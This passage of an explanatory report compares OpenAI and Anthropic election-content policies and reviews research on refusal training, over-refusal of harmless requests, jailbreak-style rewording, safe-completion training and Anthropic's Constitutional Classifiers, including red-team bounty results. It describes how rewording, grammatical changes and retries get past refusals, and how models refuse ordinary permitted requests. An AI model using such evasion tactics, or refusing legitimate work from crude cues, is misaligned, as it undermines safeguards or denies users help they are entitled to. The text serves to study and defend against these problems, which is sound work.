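| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| One speech for a candidate | Allowed | Allowed unless false or misleading |
| 10,000 individualised texts that never mention voting | Prohibited if they promote the candidate, even by implication | Allowed if honest and open about their artificial origin |
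| An "issue" ad attacking a named candidate's record | Unclear for a single script | Allowed if accurate and open about its sponsor |
| A set of invented voter letters | Prohibited | Prohibited if meant to mislead |

Requests for a campaign speech are the most likely to contain the words "vote for", and OpenAI and Anthropic both allow them. OpenAI expressly permits help with remarks that a person will deliver. Before September 2025, Anthropic's ban on campaign content would have covered these speeches.

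It is less clear whether the candidate could then have the speech turned into an email to 50,000 supporters. OpenAI lists campaign emails among its prohibited examples, but it also lets campaigns use its tools for "everyday writing". It doesn't say whether a single email counts as scaled messaging because the mailing list is long.

Suppose a campaign has a list of thousands of voters and the issue each one cares about, and wants an AI to write each voter a friendly text about what its candidate has done on that issue. OpenAI prohibits this on several grounds: the texts are individualised, there are thousands of them, and they imply support for the candidate. An invitation to a public meeting on flooding would be a closer case, because it might not imply support for anyone.

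Until November 12, Anthropic's targeting clause would have covered the texts as well. Now whether they are allowed depends mainly on whether they conceal their artificial origin. A text that claims to come from a volunteer named Sam clearly does. A text signed by the campaign that doesn't mention AI is harder to classify. Anthropic requires chatbots for the public to "disclose" that they are AI, so the word "conceal" here suggests that silence may be acceptable. But recipients will tend to assume that a chatty personal message came from a person. Anthropic's ban on spam could also cover the texts if nobody asked for them.

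Under the *Wisconsin Right to Life* test, an issue ad is free of restriction if someone could reasonably read it as lobbying. That reading does little to exempt an ad under OpenAI's policy, which covers implied advocacy and also prohibits lobbying. But OpenAI's campaign guidance doesn't define lobbying, so it is unclear how much ordinary argument about legislation the ban applies to.

The bigger uncertainty is whether a television ad counts as scaled, since it is a single text that millions of people may see. OpenAI permits help with "scripts" that a person will deliver but prohibits scaled campaign messaging in video form. On one reading, this policy allows help with writing the script for a human narrator but not with producing the finished video.

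Anthropic's policy applies the same requirements whether an ad asks people to vote or to make a phone call. The ad must be accurate, and it must not hide its sponsor. The drug manufacturers behind "Citizens for Better Medicare" would have had trouble meeting the second requirement even if all their claims about prescription drugs had been correct.

An ad's accuracy can be hard to judge. The 1996 ad against Congressman Ganske said he had voted 12 out of 12 times to weaken environmental protections. Such a count can be correct and still mislead, depending on which votes the sponsor chose and what else was in the bills. Checking would require looking up all 12 votes, which a model asked to polish the script is unlikely to do.

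OpenAI prohibits "fake voter letters", and Anthropic's ban on fake personas covers letters meant to make a view seem more popular than it is. Anthropic's ban applies only when someone uses the personas "in order to mislead", so it would permit a teacher to request the same letters for a lesson on persuasion. But the company may have no way to tell the teacher's request from a campaign's.

Real signatories complicate this further. A campaign might use AI to write 500 different letters and get a different supporter to agree to sign each one. The supporters hold the views they are signing, but a newspaper editor would assume they had written independently. OpenAI's rule on bulk messaging would cover the project. Under Anthropic's rules, the answer depends on whether signing a letter somebody else wrote misleads people about its origin, and politicians have long put their names to letters and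 speeches that other people wrote.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic tests whether its models follow the policy. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a set of 600 single prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. The set contains 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic engagement resources. Anthropic counted a response as appropriate if the model declined a harmful request or complied with a legitimate one.

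Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. If Anthropic ran each prompt once, Sonnet made one mistake. Including legitimate requests in the test was a good decision, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which someone tries to run an influence operation step by step, using tactics such as fake personas and fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, while both models almost never failed on the single prompts. This may be because a harmful project can consist of steps that each look harmless. But the long conversations also tested a different kind of abuse and gave the models more chances to fail, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap.

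In another test, models had to plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, completed more than half the tasks. The low completion rate with safeguards in place was evidently due more to refusals than to a lack of ability. Anthropic thought the models would still need substantial human direction in practice.

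A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still get a perfect score on 300 independent harmful prompts about 5% of the time, so a perfect score does not prove that the model never fails. The same applies to the 300 legitimate prompts, where a small error rate could matter a great deal because real violations are so rare.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% (roughly 1,275) were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% (roughly five) violated the election rules. If Claude wrongly refused 1% of the election conversations, it would refuse about 13 legitimate ones, more than twice the number of violations. Nothing in the April results suggests that it refuses that many, but a test of 300 legitimate prompts is too small to rule out a 1% rate with much confidence.

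Anthropic also decided which prompts were harmful, so the scores measure how well Claude agrees with the company's reading of its policy. They do not settle whether something like the campaign text that doesn't mention AI breaks the policy. Some of the correct answers may also have changed since April, because a request for individually targeted campaign messages violated the policy then and may no longer do so.

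A fixed set of prompts doesn't capture what people do after a refusal, which is the most important omission for anyone worried about evasion. Someone trying to win an election may reword the request or take it to another company's model.

### The 2026 midterms

After the election, Anthropic reported that misuse "remained rare". Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

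The published percentages are mildly reassuring about ordinary users but much weaker evidence about organised campaigns. They describe Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, while somebody sending thousands of messages would more likely connect their own software to the model. They also leave out violations that nobody recognised, and a single fake voter letter looks much like a real one.

OpenAI says it restricts or terminates access when it identifies abuse, but its election statement gives no figures for how often it has enforced the campaign rule. Rijo points out that Anthropic's old policy let it penalise users if it "learned" of a violation, whereas the new one requires only that it "suspect" one. The new policy also adds warnings as a penalty, which should reduce the harm to some users who are wrongly suspected.

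Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. This implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 in 2024, so the large multiple mainly reflects how rare the practice was then. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

An earlier analysis by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no AI disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, connect the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state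 laws.

The elections section of Anthropic's current rules requires synthetic media to be labeled as such when it falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet. An ad without a disclosure would therefore not necessarily break the rules. A fabricated speech by an opponent would need a label, but an AI-generated picture of a run-down street might not.

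The spending figures don't show whether the companies' rules worked. They don't include which AI tools the sponsors used. They measure what sponsors paid to promote ads, so one heavily promoted video counts for more than hundreds that hardly anyone saw. They also leave out personal text messages, the use OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree about most clearly.

### Complaints from both directions

Anthropic's users provided the main evidence that a campaign ban can be too restrictive. OpenAI's narrower rule avoids much of that problem by allowing research, speeches and internal work, but it still prohibits messages that deceive nobody. This is likely to hurt small campaigns most. A Senate candidate can pay people to write a different email for each group of voters, while a school board candidate with two volunteers might have found an AI model most useful for that task.

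OpenAI would presumably reply that people need time to get used to AI in politics. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary rule, but OpenAI hasn't said what would count as enough time. Its 2026 election statement refers to norms that the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies are still developing, and those may take many elections to settle.

Anthropic's own explanation of its 2025 policy change provides the best argument that its current rule is too permissive. When it relaxed its restrictions that year, it kept the ban on targeting and said it wanted to prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". A targeted message can be invasive without being misleading. For instance, a campaign might infer from a voter's data that she is worried about a sick parent and send her a truthful message about hospital closures. Targeting can also let a candidate emphasise different promises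 to different voters, which makes it hard for opponents and journalists to see the whole campaign.

In Anthropic's defence, campaigns chose their audiences long before they had chatbots, and a ban on using "individual profiles or data" could cover ordinary messages, such as a letter to parents about schools. A narrower clause could have avoided this, for example by prohibiting messages based on health or family problems the voter had never shared with the campaign. Anthropic instead removed the clause. A campaign that writes to the worried daughter must still follow the rules on privacy and deception, but no rule specifically covers campaign targeting.

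## What refusal-trained models react to

AI companies teach models to follow a usage policy partly through refusal training, which uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. The examples don't isolate what makes a request harmful. Asking how to break into a neighbour's email account is harmful because the account belongs to the neighbour, but the request also contains the words "break into". A model can do well on such examples by learning to refuse requests with those words, and it may then refuse someone who is locked out of their own shed and asks how to break into it.

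Researchers can test whether alarming words trigger refusals by writing harmless requests that contain them and counting how often the model refuses. Such refusals show that wording affects the decision, but they don't show that a harmful request in mild wording would succeed. A model that refuses any request that is harmful or contains alarming words would refuse many harmless requests, but it would also refuse every harmful one, however it was worded. Rewording helps only if, for at least some harmful requests, the model's refusal depends on alarming words.

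### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It also includes 200 harmful questions with similar wording, to catch models that answer everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6%. The paper attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models had become too sensitive to particular words.

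Words learned in training explained only some of the refusals. Llama 2 refused 38% of safe prompts with the safety instructions Meta supplied and 14% without them. Most of GPT-4's refusals were to requests for the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. It seems to have reacted to the kind of information requested without taking into account that the characters were fictional.

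Leading models have since become much better at these tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran them on six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found the classic question sets "close to saturated". But developers can train for a published test, so high scores don't prove that the habit has gone.

A more sensitive test changes one word of a request while keeping its meaning. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran this test on eight freely downloadable models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that the models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. AI judges,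 not people, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, so some of the synonyms may have softened the request a little.

The researchers also added a highly charged word to the end of harmless requests that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusals were 37 points higher than when they added a neutral word. This effect is more dramatic than the synonym result, but it is weaker evidence of a defect because in nearly all the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. A person who found a slur at the end of a question might also hesitate.

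Users can't reliably prevent refusals of harmless requests by explaining their purpose. Zhang and colleagues tried words that suggested an educational, professional or authorised purpose, and none of these groups lowered refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt invoked legal authority, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorisation had the same effect. The models may have been reacting to words that often appear in harmful requests. They may also have learned a real pattern in their training data, since people with bad intentions claim to have permission too.

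### How training can create the habit

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. In their example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, asking for help and creating a video are both harmless, but the training pairs the whole request with a refusal. The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

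To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that the harmful intent disappeared and everything else stayed. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had almost no tendency to refuse. The training minimised a weighted sum:

α × (error on harmful examples) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless examples)

Before training, the model refused 4% of the rewritten requests. After training that counted only the harmful examples (α = 1), it refused every rewritten request. When harmless examples had most of the weight (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. The researchers then reworded the requests in three steps, each less like the original, and the refusal rate fell to 45%, as one would expect if the model was reacting to resemblance to its harmful training examples.

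The harmless examples in ordinary safety training tend to be general and look nothing like the harmful ones, so they don't teach the model how the two differ. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 that matched the refusal triggers. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
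| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered, on one of three tests | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples removed most of the damage, but the model answered more harmful requests than it did with the general examples. The experiment also exaggerates the problem, since no company could sell a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is itself a surface test and may have misclassified some answers.

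The wording of the training answers also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 256 safety-related requests and varied only the answers. Some answers opened with a stock refusal and then explained it, while others gave only the explanation.

| Training answers for Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
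|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the specific problem | 80% | 4% and 5% |

A stock refusal fits every harmful request equally well, so a model can learn to produce it from a crude cue. To explain that counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use the content of the request. Kim and Kim's analysis supports this account, because the stock refusals made the models more sensitive to superficial cues. The explanations made the models slightly less safe. The effect was larger for another of the models, Mistral-7B, which went from answering none of the harmful requests on one test to answering 8%.

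These two studies provide causal evidence that training can create the habit, but in small models that academics trained on little data. Zhang and colleagues studied models that companies had released, but note that they did not show that safety training caused the sensitivity to words.

### Grammatical form

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording can also let harmful requests through. They rewrote 100 harmful requests in seven grammatical forms, keeping the meaning, and gave them to 16 open models from eight families. For each model, they compared the original commands with the form that most often produced harmful answers. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose by 15 percentage points in the most robust model and by 71 points in the least robust. Earlier work also found that simple rewording weakens refusals.

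The study counted a request as successful if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. That is a reasonable way to measure the risk from a persistent user, but combined with choosing the grammatical form that succeeded most often, it overstates the effect of an ordinary change in grammar.

The researchers then looked for signs of harm in the models' internal activity. A simple statistical test separated harmful requests from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy, whatever the grammatical form. So the information about harm was still present when the models failed to act on it. But guessing would give 50%, so the models may have represented harm only roughly.

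Researchers artificially strengthened an internal feature associated with commands in the small model Gemma 2. The model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered, but only about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked harmful. In a further check, they found no sign that phrasing an everyday request as a command was enough to trigger a refusal. Refusal in this model apparently depended on a combination of harm and form, which makes evasion possible.

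The likely cause was again the training data. Commands were overrepresented in three public training sets that the researchers examined. When the researchers trained a model on more varied grammar, its worst-case rate of harmful answers fell from 85% to 8%, with no loss of general ability.

### Evidence that harm counts for more

Several studies have tried to separate the effects of harm and wording on refusal by varying one while holding the other steady, and most find that harm has the larger effect.

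Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models rely too much on wording and neglect consequences. They wrote 600 requests, each pairing an alarming or mild background sentence with a question whose answer would be harmful or harmless. The 12 open models they tested often refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones. However, their figures also support a more favourable reading. All 12 models refused harmful requests with a mild background more often than harmless requests with an alarming one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wording mattered more than harm. The examples below show this pattern, with the first column calculated as 100% minus the share that the model answered.

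| Model | Refused harmful requests with a mild background | Refused harmless requests with an alarming background |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 9% |

Llama 3's rates are close enough to suggest that wording mattered a lot. The DeepSeek model hardly refused anything, so its failure to refuse most of the harmful requests is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Some refusals in the last column may have been reasonable, because the background sentences conveyed the user's intent as well as setting the tone.

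Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made smaller changes, editing harmful requests just enough to make them harmless while keeping the topic, key terms and structure. In 213 of 269 sets, all six models they tested refused the harmful version and answered the harmless one. The sets also had to pass a similar check with questions that the models couldn't answer, so the success rate for harm alone may have been higher. But automated checks had already removed many weaker candidates. Each edit also changed a word or two, such as the name of the target, and the models could have been reacting to those words instead of the harm. A pre-registered experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately and found that harm had a much larger effect.

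Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. The experiment copied parts of the internal activity of OLMo-3, an open model, from one request to the other and measured how refusal changed. Refusal depended on a signal associated with harm but hardly at all on the broader moral information the model used to judge right and wrong. In Llama 3.1, refusal depended on both, and the results for two other models were less conclusive.

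A signal associated with harm could still depend on how visible the harm is. Even among the most serious requests, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% when the harm lay in the user's intent. Reblitz-Richardson considers this consistent with a refusal mechanism that responds to harm on the surface of a request.

Jordan's results suggest that commercial models respond to the kind of help a user wants. The study rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, to ask instead for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests, so the topic can't have been what triggered the original refusals. The rewrites weren't evasion, because the user received something different and presumably less dangerous.

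### How far the comparison with the magic words holds

Under the magic-words rule, most courts would exempt an advertiser who avoided the listed phrases and their close equivalents. Rewording a harmful request, by contrast, only improves the odds of an answer. When Zhang and colleagues made one-word substitutions in harmful requests, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, so much of the protection usually remained. The answers became only slightly more harmful on average.

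Improved odds can still help someone who can retry freely. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. An advertiser in the 1990s did not need to rely on chance like this, but also could not have put the same ad before a judge ten times.

Harmful requests also tend to depend more on their wording than candidates' ads did, since few of those ads used the magic words. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the harmful requests used a word that no synonym free of harmful associations could replace without changing the meaning, usually because the word named the harm itself.

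Another difference is that the Supreme Court wrote its list down, whereas nobody chose the cues a model learns. Sensitivity to particular words varied considerably among Zhang and colleagues' eight models. This makes evasion less predictable, but the rule is also harder to repair, because a developer has to discover a model's cues by experiment, whereas a lawmaker can read a list of phrases and see that it is too short.

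The comparison therefore holds for part of what these models do. It fits best where the training data were narrow, as in the small models that refused maths problems, and less well for the leading commercial models, although there is much less public evidence about them.

### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by changing what the training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 fully answered the one that read like a neutral engineering question and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The details would have been equally dangerous in either answer, just as the two "Jane Doe" ads would have had much the same effect on voters.

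Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, grades the answer instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on further requests and receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

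Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The table uses invented scores for a dual-use request, one whose answer could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, including the dangerous part | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
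| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the two scores, the dangerous answer gets zero, and the model scores highest by being as useful as it safely can. If OpenAI added them instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for a bare refusal.

OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The old test was whether a request sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. This functional test should be harder to evade by rewording, because rephrasing the request doesn't make the same answer any safer. But an AI grader has to apply the test during training, and the old problem could return if the grader reacts to alarming words in the answers.

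One remaining rule still depends on what the user says. If someone states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. Users can evade this rule by not mentioning the plan, as advertisers did by leaving out "vote for", but they gain only general information that the policy already considers safe enough for everyone.

### Results and costs

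OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, gave safe answers to dual-use requests 9 percentage points more often than o3, and to openly malicious requests 10 points more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models intended to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was again safer on dual-use requests, and the two were about equally safe on the rest.

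Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity, using their own judgment of what was safe. The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe, matched pair | 87% | 90% |
| Answers rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, matched pair | 30% | 53% |
| Judged more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

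The matched pair suggests that the new training improved helpfulness more than safety. The training also made the remaining mistakes less serious. In a separate test with 620 biology requests, graders rated 43% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. This is a natural risk of the method, because a model trained to offer something useful has more chances to offer too much. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

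Some legitimate users also get less help. A licensed fireworks technician would have got the figures from o3, while GPT-5 withheld them and recommended manuals and professional standards. The helpfulness scores can hide this loss because they count only answers that graders considered safe, which excludes o3's full answer. The scoring scale also gives a bare refusal 1 point out of 4 and a concrete alternative 3, which helps explain why the score on malicious requests rose by more than a full point in the matched pair. That increase doesn't mean malicious users were satisfied with the alternatives.

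### Follow-up studies in 2026

Safe completion makes the refusal rate a poor measure of safety, since a model can limit an answer without refusing. When *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use request outright, while DeepSeek R1 refused none but answered some only in part. But a partial answer isn't always a sign of caution. Only 32% of 540 partial answers from one group of models came with a safety-related reason.

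In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models adjust their answers to the user's purpose. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each dual-use request came in five wordings. On average, models answered all five safely for 53% of the tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. Chance probably explains some of this variation, because many models give different answers even to an identical request.

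The study also gives reason to doubt that general answers are safe. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 58% of the general answers to dual-use requests as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Models may have kept their answers general when the request was especially risky, so the figures don't show that vagueness makes an answer worse. The grader may also have been stricter than OpenAI's policy, which permits some broad overviews of criminal methods.

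Most of the 20 models came from other companies, so the averages don't show how well OpenAI's method works. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for answers that were both safe and helpful, at 0.56 out of 1. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it the requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, it frequently chose a limited answer or a refusal, so its unsafe answers often did not result from a failure to detect the risk.

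*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (June 2026) describes a training method that addresses a similar gap between a model's reasoning and its answer. The method gives one reward for exploring the unsafe interpretations of a request and a separate reward for reaching a safe final answer. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless requests than models with standard safety training, because they could think through a risky reading without having to stop there.

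## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Safe-completion training still relies on the model to limit its own answer. A safety classifier can stop a harmful answer the model failed to withhold. But a classifier will make the same mistakes as the model if it reacts to the same alarming words. How much rewording helps someone evade a classifier depends on what the classifier takes into account.

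| Design | Basis for the decision | What a rewording has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Listed words and phrases | Only those words |
| Classifier trained on fixed harm categories | Resemblance to labelled examples | Enough of the message that it no longer resembles the harmful examples |
| Classifier trained on examples generated from a written policy | Resemblance to a much more varied set of examples | More of the message, because the examples already include many rewordings |
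| Classifier that judges the answer together with the request | The whole exchange | Both sides, so that the harm stays hidden even when they are read together |
| Model that reads a policy at run time | The policy and the message | What the message appears to mean under the policy |

### Word lists and fixed categories

A word list, like the Supreme Court's eight phrases, checks for specific words. It is cheap to run and predictable, and it works well when the word itself is the problem, such as a slur that a children's app should never display.

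Developers build a conventional classifier by labeling thousands of messages as safe or unsafe under a fixed set of harm categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Swapping one word may not get a harmful message past the classifier, but a message that looks unlike the examples can get through. If a company changes its policy, it has to retrain the classifier.

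Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several systems on posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers had labelled by hand under Bluesky's own rules. In a random sample, 2.7% of posts broke the rules. Bluesky's existing system, which combines automated labels with human moderators, caught only 12% of these but flagged no permitted posts. Llama Guard, a classifier built to screen AI conversations, did much worse than the general-purpose model it was built on. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system misses few violations and wrongly flags few permitted posts, was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

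Specialised classifiers did much better in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers. The best specialised systems and the best general-purpose models both detected 93–96% of harmful content, but the specialised ones typically ran about five times as fast. However, this test left out borderline messages and used standard harm categories, while the Bluesky test used ordinary posts and one platform's own rules. A classifier with fixed categories can be a good choice for a company whose policy matches them.

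### Turning a written policy into training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written policy that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content in plain language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave in general. A version about chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits acquiring restricted chemicals.

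Anthropic turns the two lists into training data. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Anthropic then has the examples translated, paraphrased and recast, without changing their meaning, in styles that people have used to get around safeguards. It adds new evasion attempts devised by a model and harmless requests from contractors, and trains the classifiers on the mixture.

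The paraphrasing addresses the weakness of relying on magic words, because when the same prohibited request appears in many wordings, all labelled harmful, no single phrase is a reliable cue. The classifier does better by learning what the wordings share. In Anthropic's experiments, classifiers generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of rewriting. The list of permitted content also matters, for the same reason that closely matched harmless examples helped in Xue and colleagues' refusal training.

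The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the whole request. The output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it, and after each token it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer at that point. The output classifier's training minimised this sum:

λ × (error in predicting the next token) + the sum, over every position in the answer, of (error in predicting whether the full answer is harmful)

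The first term, weighted by λ, helps keep training stable. The second penalises a classifier that detects a harmful answer only at the end, when the user has already read most of it.

Screening answers makes it harder to evade the rules by rewording a request, because a mildly worded question can still produce an answer full of dangerous detail. In a sample of attempts by people Anthropic had invited to break the system, Claude with only its safety training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both the input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

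### Testing the 2025 system

The prototype behind those last figures refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic used it to test whether anyone could find a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of prohibited questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when Anthropic required only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six.

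The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal, because an approach that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasons that building such a weapon takes many steps, so a person without expertise would need reliable answers to almost all of them. That makes sense for weapons, but it doesn't apply to most of a usage policy, because someone who wants a fake voter letter, for example, needs only one answer.

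Rewording was one of the two main approaches in the most serious reports. Participants made questions look harmless and sometimes got answers that scored well. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied, because the automated grader gave credit for loosely related technical detail. If so, these participants gave up some of what they wanted by rewording, whereas most advertisers lost little by leaving out "vote for".

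Anthropic then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers. It tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated attempts to get chemical-weapons information. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and Claude with the classifiers blocked more than 95%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry, so the extra refusals mainly affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

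Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, gives the results of a week-long public test in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their approaches universal and another borderline.

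Anthropic had made the test easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a person without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep trying until they found something the classifiers missed. In normal operation, Anthropic could have updated the classifiers after seeing what people tried.

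### Judging the answer together with the request

Screening requests and answers separately left a weakness, because an answer can look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request.

In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in light of the request. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheap check in front of it and sent it only the exchanges that the check flagged as suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other studies that used the same arrangement.

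In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity at a given token, *w* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model already computes *a* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens before converting it to a probability, so that one high-scoring token could not cause a whole answer to be flagged. When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

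The table compares the versions. A "serious weakness" means an approach that got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
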